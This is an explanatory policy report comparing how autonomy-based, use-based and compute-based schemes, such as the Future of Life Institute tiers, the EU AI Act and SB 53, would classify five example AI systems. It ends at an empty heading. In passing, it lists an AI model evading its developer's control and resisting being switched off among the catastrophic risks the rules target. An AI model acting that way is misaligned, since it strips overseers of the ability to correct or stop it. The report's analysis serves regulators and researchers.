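# Classifying AI systems by autonomy, by use and by training compute: five systems compared

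## What are the three ways of sorting AI systems, and which systems are tested here?

A tier scheme sorts AI systems into ranked classes and attaches different legal duties to each class. Lawmakers and campaigners have based such schemes on three measures: how independently a system acts, what its maker intends people to use it for, and how much computation went into training it. These schemes often rank the same product differently. This is usually only a legal inconvenience, but it becomes a safety problem when a system that could kill many people or do enormous damage ends up in a class with few or no duties.

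The main argument for tiers is proportionality. When the EU was preparing its AI Act, its general law on AI, an estimate put the share of AI systems that would face no requirements at 85%, according to the European Commission. A single set of duties would be either too heavy for those systems or too weak for the rest. California legislators wrote into the findings of SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier (AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's unofficial copy of the statute). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), a proposal from a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, cites older practice, such as testing nuclear reactors in a different category from sandwiches and the United States' sorting of drugs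 into five classes.

Deciding what to sort by is harder. The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces that article of the AI Act, defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Nobody can observe either directly in a new product, so every scheme sorts by something easier to observe that its designers expect to accompany harm. Each of these proxies fails in different cases.

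### Models, systems and some vocabulary

Much of the disagreement between the schemes begins with what they classify. Some rules apply to models and others to systems, and the line between the two is not fully settled. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) screened 896 academic papers and manually reviewed regulations, standards and policy documents. It collected 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms but only 43 of "AI model", and many were ambiguous about the boundary between the two. For systems built on neural networks, it proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface for inputs and outputs. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts, and the architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use them. The AI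 Act draws the line in about the same place, treating a model as a system once someone adds components such as a user interface. For example, ChatGPT is a system, and GPT-3.5 was the model that powered it in early 2023.

The distinction between a model and a service built on it has mattered in real disputes. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data used to train GPT-3.5, then let the service return after OpenAI added disclosures. As Sun and colleagues point out, that remedy applied to the service, while the data may have stayed embedded in the model. In China, by contrast, a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. It faulted the developers rather than the underlying model because components they had added had drawn the material out.

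A developer can keep a model's trained parameters on its own servers or publish them. A model is open-weight if anyone can download, run and modify its trained parameters. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. To let it act, engineers wrap it in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory and a loop to act in. The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. In agent mode, a model runs in a scaffold and takes many steps without a person approving each one. EU law has no separate category for agents. The European Commission thinks an agent will typically contain a general-purpose AI model (the EU AI Act's term for a model that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) and will usually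 have an interface, which makes it an AI system too. The Act's rules for general-purpose models and its rules for AI systems can then both apply.

FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on the kind of number computers use for decimals. Developers count training compute as a total in FLOP and hardware speed in FLOP per second, and it is easy to confuse the two. For language models there is a common rule of thumb for the total:

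training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of tokens in the training data

A token is a word or a fragment of one. For a model with a billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives 9 × 10^22 FLOP. This is close to the 10^23 FLOP that the European Commission regards as typical for a model of that size trained on a large dataset. For 30 billion parameters and the same data, it gives 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

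The last term, intended purpose, is a legal one, meaning the use that a system's provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) add contracts, terms of service and usage policies to these sources. Excluding a sensitive use in the terms of service does not put it outside the intended purpose if the provider's examples and marketing promote it. Still, most of the evidence comes from documents that the provider wrote. By the Act's definition, reasonably foreseeable misuse falls outside the intended purpose.

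### What each scheme measures, who measures it and when

The Future of Life Institute's proposal, which no legislature has enacted, is the example of a scheme that grades systems by autonomy. It rates a system on autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of capability, application and learning) and intelligence (competence at tasks). The number of strong traits determines a Risk Tier from 0 to 3, while Tier 4 depends on compute alone. The Institute supplies definitions and examples but does not say who decides whether a trait is strong. National authorities become involved only afterwards, through the duties that apply to training and deployment. In the higher tiers, a lab must register, or get a safety plan approved before it trains a system. A developer seeking approval therefore has to classify a system that does not yet exist, based on traits that only tests of the finished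 system could confirm.

A use-based scheme ranks systems by intended purpose. The leading example is the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI systems. A system can be classed as high-risk because its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses or because it has a safety role in a regulated product. The provider, meaning whoever develops the system or commissions it and markets it under its own name, must make this assessment itself before the system goes on the market or into service. Market surveillance authorities supervise. The classification can change later. According to the European Commission's draft guidelines, a company that redirects a product from a use that is not high-risk to a listed use legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. These duties are not yet in force. After amendments in 2026, the rules for listed uses apply from 2 December 2027 and those for AI in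 regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note its staff have since updated.

A compute-based scheme ranks models by the computation used to train them. SB 53 does this with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. So does the part of the AI Act on general-purpose models, which presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP belongs in its top class, models with systemic risk. Here too the developer measures its own model, but it can do so very early. The European Commission expects providers to estimate the total before a large training run starts, and lets them base the estimate on either the model's architecture or the hardware. They must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. SB 53 covers a developer as soon as it begins training with the intention of using enough compute to pass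 its threshold. It also counts the compute used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the further training that turns a raw model into a product.

The EU's AI Act combines two of these schemes. It regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities, usually judged by training compute. One product can therefore have two classifications, one for the system and another for the model inside it. The Commission can also designate a model below the compute threshold as a systemic-risk model, and it may consider the model's autonomy and use of tools in each case. The Act has no separate scale for autonomy.

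### "High risk" and catastrophic risk

The schemes also use the word "risk" for different harms, so calling a system "high-risk" means little unless one knows whose class is meant. The EU's high-risk class exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include exam-scoring software, which may decide who gets an education, and credit scoring that denies people a loan. Regulators have good reason to worry about these harms, which are serious for the person concerned, but no plausible fault in exam-scoring software would kill fifty people. The Act's separate category of systemic risk covers effects that can spread at scale from the most capable general-purpose models, including, according to the European Commission, loss of control over the model. The Future of Life Institute's tiers are meant to ensure that a system's makers can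 control it.

To compare the schemes on the worst outcomes, one needs a definition of catastrophe from outside the EU list, and SB 53 has a usable one. In the statute, whose text AGORA holds, catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model, through the way its developer builds, stores, uses or deploys it, will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or that causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The incident has to be of one of these kinds:

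- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- with no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute excludes a model's output if much the same information is publicly available from a source other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model of the kind the statute covers). It also excludes lawful activities of the federal government, and harms involving the model in combination with other software if the model did not contribute materially.

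SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers only frontier models, which the statute defines by compute. A smaller model could therefore never pose a catastrophic risk in the statute's sense, which would spoil the comparison. The legislators acknowledge in their findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be necessary. This report therefore applies SB 53's amounts of harm and kinds of incident to any system, without the compute condition. Under-classification means placing a system in a lower tier than its potential harm warrants, and over-classification means placing it in a higher one.

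### The five test systems

The frontier chat assistant is a product from one of the largest developers, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini in 2026. The developer offers it to the public for almost any purpose, but keeps the parameters private and does not publish the training compute. The assistant needs testing in two configurations, which have the same parameters and training compute. In plain chat, it returns one answer to each message, and a person decides what to do with the answer. In agent mode, the model runs in a scaffold with a web browser, files and a place to execute code, and it works through long jobs without approval for each step.

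The hiring screener reads job applications, scores each applicant on work history and education, and gives a recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter makes the final choice. The vendor sells it only for screening applicants, and it uses a small, specialised model, not a general-purpose language model. HiredScore, owned by the software company Workday, is a commercial product of roughly this type.

The robotaxi is a passenger car that carries paying customers around a defined part of a city with no human driver, as Waymo's cars do in several American cities. Remote staff can advise a stuck car but do not steer it. The software's only job is driving, and people's lives constantly depend on it.

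The coding agent is a mid-sized open-weight model, with a few tens of billions of parameters, running in an open-source scaffold. The scaffold lets the model repeatedly read a codebase, edit files, run terminal commands and test the result until the model marks the task as finished. A user can run both on their own hardware, where no company monitors them. One example is Devstral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model from the French developer Mistral, running in the OpenHands scaffold. The model's maker, the scaffold's maker and the person who combines the two may be different parties, which complicates any rule that places duties on "the provider".

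The narrow superhuman systems are AlphaFold and MuZero, both from Google DeepMind. They beat human experts at their tasks but cannot hold a conversation. AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids, and biologists use it routinely. MuZero learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games without anyone programming the rules into it. It is a research system from 2019 with no 2026 product, but it is a useful check on the Future of Life Institute's definitions because the institute uses it, like AlphaFold, to illustrate them.

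### Applying the rules

This report applies each rule as written to what is publicly known about each system. It flags verdicts that depend on an undisclosed fact, most often training compute. SB 53 does not help much with this, because the transparency reports it requires from developers must include details such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. The report also flags verdicts that depend on a judgement, because a word such as "strong" or "significant" is not tied to a measurement and two careful people could read it differently.

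To keep the comparison fair, this report treats each system as if its maker offered it in both the EU and California, even where, like Waymo's American robotaxis, it operates in only one of them. It also treats the Future of Life Institute's proposal as if it were law, and the EU's high-risk rules as if they already applied. The Commission's draft guidelines are the best official reading of those high-risk rules so far, but they would not bind anyone even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

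## How does an autonomy-graded scheme assign a tier?

Under the Future of Life Institute's proposal of February 2025, a system goes straight into Risk Tier 4 if it used more than 10^27 FLOP in training or runs at more than 10^20 FLOP per second. Otherwise, its tier is the number of strong traits it has, which requires a yes-or-no judgement on each trait.

### The definitions and the count

The Institute defines each strong trait in a sentence and adds a few examples and non-examples:

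- Autonomy is strong if the system can perform tasks of many steps, or take complex actions in the real world, "without significant human oversight or intervention". Self-driving vehicles, robots and financial trading bots qualify. GPT-4 and image classifiers do not.
- Generality is strong if the system has a wide scope of application, performs tasks that nobody deliberately trained it for, and has a significant ability to learn new ones. GPT-4 and MuZero qualify. AlphaFold, self-driving vehicles and image generators do not.
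- Intelligence is strong if the system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general model has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold, MuZero and o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, qualify. GPT-4 and Siri do not.

AlphaFold outperforms every human at its one task but does not act on its own, so it has one strong trait and belongs in Tier 1. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, is also in Tier 1, but its strong trait is generality. It could answer questions, write text and help with basic coding, but it was inaccurate and inconsistent and reasoned poorly. o3 kept that breadth and could also answer science questions at PhD level, so it has two strong traits and belongs in Tier 2. The Institute does not give a tier for GPT-4, but its lists imply Tier 1. GPT-4 is a large improvement on GPT-3, but it is still general without being autonomous or at expert level.

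Each tier carries duties for training and for deployment:

| Risk Tier | What puts a system there | Duties for training | Duties for deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No strong trait | None | None |
| 1 | One strong trait | None | National authorities audit the system's safety, including by red-teaming |
| 2 | Two strong traits | The lab registers with its national authority | National authorities approve an assessment in which the company shows that the risk of major harm is below an authorised level |
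| 3 | All three strong traits | The lab's national authority approves a safety and security plan in advance | National authorities certify the company's formal proof that the system meets required specifications |
| 4 | More than 10^27 FLOP in training, or more than 10^20 FLOP per second in operation | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap | Ban, until an international agreement lifts the cap |

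The Tier 1 audits include red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. Some attacks come from outside, and others are by testers who can inspect the system's internals. In Tier 2, the company must quantify the danger. The Institute models this requirement on nuclear power. It says American regulators allow a plant only if the company's study finds a yearly meltdown risk below one in a million. From Tier 1 up, the relevant authorities are those of every country where people can use the system, which could be nearly all countries for an online product.

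Tier 3 requires a mathematical proof that the system meets specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, resistance to malicious use and a kill switch that nobody can remove. The proof must also show that the system will never resist being turned off. Engineers can prove simple properties of short programs, but nobody knows how to prove these properties for a large neural network, so Tier 3 comes close to a ban on products built the way current ones are. The Institute hopes that AI systems will soon write verifiable software to replace such networks.

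The compute limits in Tier 4 apply regardless of what a system does. A weather model trained with 2 × 10^27 FLOP would be banned, as would an attempt at superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), a March 2025 essay by one of the Institute's founders, explains the reasoning behind the limits. It puts GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of the 10^27 limit, and notes that no existing model had reached that limit.

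An existing system could reach the speed limit of 10^20 FLOP per second. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed only about 3 × 10^15 FLOP per second to produce text as fast as a person thinks. But he also estimates that o3 spent between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, and that a competent person solves one in 10 to 100 seconds. To match that person's speed, o3 would have to run at about 10^20 FLOP per second. So o3, the Institute's own example of a Tier 2 system, could move to Tier 4 if someone ran it at full effort on enough hardware, and return to Tier 2 if they slowed it down.

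The Institute does not explain how to count either quantity. Aguirre offers a method that starts from a single output and counts every calculation that could have changed it, including those in training. The count for a distilled model, a small model trained on a larger one's output, therefore includes the larger model's compute.

### Aguirre's liability version

Aguirre also uses the three properties in a rule about who pays for harm, mainly because such a rule could be adopted quickly. The EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to entry into force, and he doubts there is that much time. Developers are already liable for damage, so a legislature could increase their liability for the most dangerous systems without first writing detailed standards.

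Under ordinary liability, an injured person usually has to prove that a particular company was at fault. Aguirre expects this to fail for advanced AI, because many companies contribute to one system and nobody fully understands how it works. He proposes that the law treat creating and operating a highly autonomous, general and capable system as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. Liability would then be strict, so a company would pay for the harm even if it took every care. It would also be joint and several, so all the parties responsible for the system would be liable and would have to sort out the shares among themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. Judges could also halt work that endangers the public.

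A company returns to ordinary liability if it qualifies for one of several safe harbours:

- Its model stayed below a compute threshold, in training and in operation, at least ten times lower than the Tier 4 limits. That means 10^26 FLOP and 10^19 FLOP per second at most.
- The system is weak, roughly meaning below human expert level at its intended tasks.
- The system is narrow, with a fixed and quite limited range of tasks that the developer specifically designed and trained it for.
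- The system is passive, which means that "even under modest modification" it has very little ability to act or to complete complex tasks without direct human involvement.
- The developer can guarantee that it is safe, secure and controllable, by proof or by a risk analysis that finds a negligible level of expected harm.

A general, autonomous personal assistant with limited competence would qualify, for example, as would an expert system that only answers questions.

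For the compute harbour, credible estimates are enough. For the others, the developer has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough, and an agency or an auditor with an agency's credentials has to approve it. This improves on the Institute's table, which assigns nobody to decide whether a trait is strong. A developer who wants the lighter rule has to show that a property is missing. If the developer never claims a safe harbour, the question goes to a court. Aguirre would leave it to consortia of companies, working with non-profits and government agencies, to define the terms and guide the courts, so the firms with the most to lose from a demanding definition of "passive" would help write it.

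The compute safe harbour fits poorly with the others because it does not depend on the three properties. A small model that was autonomous, general and expert would escape strict liability but still count as Tier 3 for regulators.

Aguirre does not think that liability can prevent large-scale harm by itself. He sees it as a way to change companies' incentives until regulation arrives, at which point complying with the regulation would become the safe harbour. For that later stage he has a tier table of his own, published a month after the Institute's. The tiers and the training duties are the same, but several other things are not:

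- In Tier 1, the audits and red-teaming disappear. Authorities might require a safety case, depending on the system's risk and use.
- In Tier 2, independent audits with red-teaming come on top of the limit on the risk of major harm.
- In Tier 3, a safety case replaces the formal proof. It still has to guarantee a bounded risk, and the specifications now include alignment with human values.
- Autonomy is strong if the system can do long tasks without much oversight or "can easily be made to" do them.

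The definition of Tier 4 is ambiguous because it covers any model that "also" exceeds the limits. On its own, this could mean only models already in Tier 3, but elsewhere in the essay Aguirre applies the limits to every model.

The wider definition of autonomy would bring many more systems into Tier 3, but the tier's requirement would be easier to meet, because a company could conceivably produce a safety case for a neural network. The Institute's version puts fewer systems in Tier 3 but imposes a duty that almost none of them could meet. Anyone who cites "the" Future of Life Institute tiers should check which of the two tables they are using.

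### Scales that grade autonomy alone

Other authors grade autonomy by itself, and on a finer scale. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. They imagine one agent with a fixed model, a fixed set of tools and one request, for help in understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. Then they vary only what the user does:

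- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans and directs the work while the agent helps on request, for example by summarising a page. Microsoft Copilot works like this.
- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. Both sides plan and divide up the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time. The authors put OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, at this level.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and carries out the work, and it asks for preferences and expert knowledge along the way.
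- At Level 4 the user is an approver, and hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature for a consequential action.
- At Level 5 the user is an observer, with an activity log to read and an emergency off-switch.

This framework treats autonomy as separate from competence. A very capable agent can be at a low level because its developer makes it consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on simple tasks. Feng and colleagues also distinguish autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out intentions, which depends partly on tools. Software that runs all day in the background but can only call a calculator has high autonomy and low agency.

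These levels carry no legal duties, so they are not yet a tier scheme. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes the nearest thing to one, an autonomy certificate that would state the highest level at which a particular agent may operate in a particular environment. The paper's final version suggests that the issuer could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models, or a private company. The developer would submit the agent with evidence that it never exceeds the level claimed, and the issuer would run its own private tests. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to reapply.

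In the proposed test, called an assisted evaluation, the agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If its score passes a threshold, it is at Level 5. If it fails, a helper begins to approve or reject its actions, then in later rounds gives advice, and so on until the agent passes. The least involvement with which it passes sets the level. This procedure is practical, and the Institute has nothing comparable, but it doesn't show why an agent needs help. The developer may have made the agent stop and ask, or the agent may not be very good at the tasks. In the latter case, a better model could raise the level without any change to the agent's controls.

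An agent at a higher level isn't always more dangerous. Feng and colleagues compare a Level 5 agent that can earn money on its own with a Level 4 agent that can do so only after the user clicks to approve. If a click is all the Level 4 agent needs, the risks are about the same. They also worry that bored users will approve whatever the agent proposes.

Some related proposals use autonomy to decide who should pay when an agent causes harm. In *An Autonomy-Based Classification*, presented at a workshop of the 2024 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Smakman, Soder and colleagues proposed an autonomy scale for AI agents modelled on British law on automated vehicles, under which responsibility passes from the person in the car to the company behind the software once the car drives itself. A 2025 policy brief of the same name, published by the think tank Interface, grew out of the paper and has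 five levels. At Levels 1 and 2, an agent does narrow tasks under substantial oversight, and liability stays mostly with the user. At Level 5, it decides and acts with minimal human intervention, and the developers bear more of the liability. The brief is inconsistent about Level 3, where responsibility starts to shift according to the summary but the user is still in charge according to the main text.

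Interface would consider strict liability for Level 5, and perhaps for Level 4 if built-in checks such as approval of plans and transactions do not reduce the risk enough. This is broader than Aguirre's rule. An agent that operates unsupervised on the open web and makes frequent mistakes could face strict liability under Interface's scale, but could claim the safe harbour for weak systems under Aguirre's design. Which is better depends on the harm one fears. Incompetent agents cause accidents, and their lack of skill does not make those accidents less harmful to the people affected. Aguirre is worried about systems that nobody could outwit or stop, and a system must be highly competent to pose that danger.

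An agent's level depends on its range of tasks and access to tools as well as its autonomy. Interface prefers this scale to the alternatives because compute is a poor guide to how much control a user keeps, and use-based rules are awkward for products with many uses. It also expects the scale to encourage developers to build in approvals and other controls to stay at a lower level. But users might choose the most autonomous agent available, believing that someone else will be liable, so the brief proposes that developers and users both keep some liability.

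### Autonomy as a capability and as a setting

These schemes use "autonomy" to mean different things. Feng and colleagues grade a setting, meaning how much supervision the product actually has. Aguirre, with "can easily be made to", grades a capability, meaning what a system could do without supervision if someone let it. The Institute's scheme is somewhere between them. Its definition refers to what a system "is able to" do, which suggests capability, but its list of non-examples includes GPT-4, even though programmers had been putting that model into scaffolds such as AutoGPT since 2023.

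o3 shows how much depends on this. Suppose that it answers questions in a chat window, one at a time. It is general and expert but does not act, so it is in Tier 2. Now put the same parameters in a scaffold with a browser and a terminal, and leave it to work through long jobs alone. If autonomy is a setting, the third trait has become strong and the system moves to Tier 3. If autonomy is a capability, the scaffold changes nothing, because a model that can easily be made to do long jobs already belonged in Tier 3 when it was only chatting. (Whether o3 could do them well enough is a further judgement. Aguirre lists a "tooled and scaffolded" o3 as a possible example of a system with significant but limited autonomy.)

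The setting reading fits badly with Tier 3's requirement of approval before training, because a customer, who may have no connection with the lab, can add a scaffold a year after training has ended, when it is too late for that approval. The setting reading therefore makes it easy to place a model in too low a tier when other people can easily turn it into an agent. Aguirre would not exempt open-weight models, and he would have regulators assume that people will remove any safeguard they can.

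The capability reading avoids this, but it would put nearly every general model at expert level in Tier 3, including chat assistants, unless developers can make such models hard to turn into autonomous systems. Aguirre concedes that this may be difficult for very general and capable systems. He says developers might do it by deliberately training models to plan poorly, or by building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Otherwise, Tier 2 would contain little except narrow experts that act alone and general agents that are not very good. A difference of a few words in the definition would therefore decide whether the most widely used AI products need a risk estimate or the strictest guarantees in the scheme.

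### Problems with the count

Autonomy is the hardest of the three traits to define, but "strong" is also vague when applied to the other two. Aguirre reports that o1, the model before o3, scored 78% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions on which human experts average 70%. On that evidence its intelligence is strong, yet Aguirre's table of AI types gives o1 as an example of a system that performs at the average human level. Both judgements are defensible, since o1 was better at science exams than at many other things, but they put it in different tiers. The definition requires expert performance across "a broad range of tasks" without specifying which tasks or how many.

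The count also treats a system that just matches human experts the same as one that far surpasses all of them, because both get a yes for intelligence. Above Tier 3, only compute separates systems, so if someone managed to train a superintelligence with 10^26 FLOP, it would be subject to the same duties as a human-level agent.

The scheme also gives the traits equal weight. An app that identifies birds from photographs as well as an ornithologist does has one strong trait, intelligence. GPT-4 also has one, generality, as does a clumsy delivery robot, autonomy. All three would need safety audits by national authorities, which seems excessive for the bird app. In Tier 2, the requirements can be too light. A program that can only break into computer networks, but does so unattended and at expert level, has two strong traits. It could plausibly carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human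 oversight, one of the catastrophes on SB 53's list, yet it faces the same requirements as a weak general-purpose assistant that acts on its own. Aguirre seems aware of the problem, since he says in a note that an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier than the count gives it.

A designated assessor with a set test would help resolve these cases. Autonomy can at least be tested with the assisted evaluation, although Interface considers realistic benchmarks of agent autonomy an open research question. Neither the Institute nor Aguirre proposes a test for any of the three traits. A lab that classifies its own system would have a strong incentive to rate one of the traits as weak, especially at the border between Tiers 2 and 3, where the duties become much heavier.

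The scheme's proponents mainly argue that the worst danger comes from combining the three traits. Only humans currently have all three at a high level, and the Institute argues that a machine with all three could replace people, individually or as a species. If the machine lacks any one of them, people can still do something it cannot. On this view, which trait is missing matters less than whether any is missing, so weighting them equally is a reasonable simplification. The argument works better for loss of control than for misuse, since a malicious user may need only a narrow tool to do serious harm.

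The scheme is also meant to influence what developers build. A company that finds Tier 3 too expensive can make its system narrower or keep a person in charge of it, and Aguirre expects many to do so. An unclear boundary between tiers matters less if most companies stay well away from it. I think Aguirre's expectation is plausible for companies that have a choice, but less so where customers want the very combination that the scheme discourages.

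Aguirre wants a definition as crisp as possible for what the world must prohibit, chiefly runaway superintelligence, and compute supplies one that outsiders can verify. There will always be grey areas in what the world only has to manage, and for those he relies on strong institutions, probably including a new agency. But a fixed compute threshold will not stay useful for long. He cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the most capable systems followed the same trend, after five years 10^25 FLOP would achieve what had taken 10^27. Aguirre accepts that regulators might then have to lower the cap, or classify systems by risk or capability in more detail, which would bring them back to deciding what counts as "strong".

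## Where does a frontier chat assistant land?

Legislators wrote compute thresholds with this kind of system in mind. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the EU's threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, which at the time came from a handful of companies. A compute-based scheme should therefore classify frontier chat assistants more clearly than other systems, and the EU's does. The American state laws are harder for outsiders to apply, because their threshold is ten times higher and developers do not publish their models' training compute.

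### The EU's presumption at 10^25 FLOP

A general-purpose AI model enters the EU's top class, models with systemic risk, if it has "high-impact capabilities", which roughly means that it is among the most capable models in existence, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Article 51* page calls for suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, to judge those capabilities. Training compute above 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that the model has them. A model trained with less could in principle qualify on its test results, but the article specifies no benchmark or score, so in practice classification depends mostly on compute.

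A provider must notify the Commission and include the information showing that the model qualifies. It can attach an argument that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary, this argument must rest on the model's capabilities. It might work for a mediocre model produced by an inefficient training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP. For a frontier chat assistant, it would be hard to reconcile with the maker's claim to customers that the model is one of the best in the world.

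The European Commission's *Article 52* page sets out the rest of the procedure. If the Commission finds the provider's argument too weak, it rejects the argument and the model stays in the top class. If a provider doesn't report a model and the Commission finds out, the Commission can designate the model itself. It must also publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. The article doesn't require the list to include compute figures, so the list may show that a model is in the class without showing how far above the threshold it is.

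Annex XIII to the Act has seven criteria for designating a model below the threshold, which the Commission can do on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The first three, as Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13* reproduces them, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the dataset and the amount of training compute. The others, which Springlex's *Annex XIII* also carries, are:

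- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images;
- its results on benchmarks and evaluations, taking into account how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, its level of autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the law presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users have access;
- its number of registered end-users.

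The annex assigns no weights to these criteria. The European Commission says that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive", so the EU's compute-based scheme can take autonomy into account, but only if officials choose to. A popular assistant would easily meet the business-user criterion. If a developer trained an equally good model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the Commission would have good grounds to designate it, but the model would stay out of the top class until it was designated. A provider that disputes its designation can request a reassessment after six months if it gives new and detailed reasons.

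Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *Complaints channel downstream providers using general purpose AI models*. Providers of systemic-risk models must also evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity (European Commission, 2025). The Commission alone enforces these rules. The risk assessment must consider what the model could do autonomously and how people might use it in agents, so agent mode affects what the provider has to assess but not the model's class.

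A provider needs no one's approval to train a systemic-risk model or put it on the market, whereas even Tier 2 of the Future of Life Institute's proposal would require national authorities to approve a risk estimate before deployment.

The 10^25 threshold is still in the Act as consolidated at 27 July 2026, after that year's amendments. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example after improvements in algorithms or hardware. If training runs keep growing and the threshold stays the same, the class will include more and more models that are no longer among the most advanced.

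### The threshold of 10^26 FLOP in three American states

California, New York and Illinois all define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* repeats California's definition of a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. A chat assistant's model easily meets this definition of a foundation model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the three laws also share the definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53.

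Each law then divides developers by revenue. A "large frontier developer" had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. In California, a frontier developer of any size must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A large one must also publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which describes how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased parameters from theft. Normally every three months, large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

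| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the full duties | None | $500 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Serious incidents reportable | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, with a 24-hour rule for urgent cases |
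| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement that identifies its owners. It also requires the developer to pay a share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company and its contacts, not the model, so filing it is more like registering a business than passing a safety review. The law exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state.

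Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 7 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first of these laws to require an independent third party to audit compliance each year. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) describes incident reporting rules similar to New York's. Both states set penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which are small amounts for a company with billions in revenue.

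New York also changed a threshold in 2026. The original RAISE Act used compute to define which developers had the heaviest duties. An amendment replaced that definition with California's revenue test, and LegiPlex's *S08828* (2026) records it as becoming law on 27 March. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to their present level. California's numbers did not change, but from 1 January 2027 its Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them. It must consider whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered, which they mostly cannot do at present.

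The revenue test makes no difference to the assistant considered here, since its maker is one of the largest developers. It matters more for a well-funded start-up that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP before it has much revenue. In California that company would have to report incidents and publish basic facts about the model, but it would not need a framework or a published assessment of catastrophic risk, even though its model could be just as dangerous as a larger developer's. Under these laws, how much anyone learns about the hazard therefore depends partly on revenue, which measures how much regulation a company can afford.

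### Published estimates and undisclosed figures

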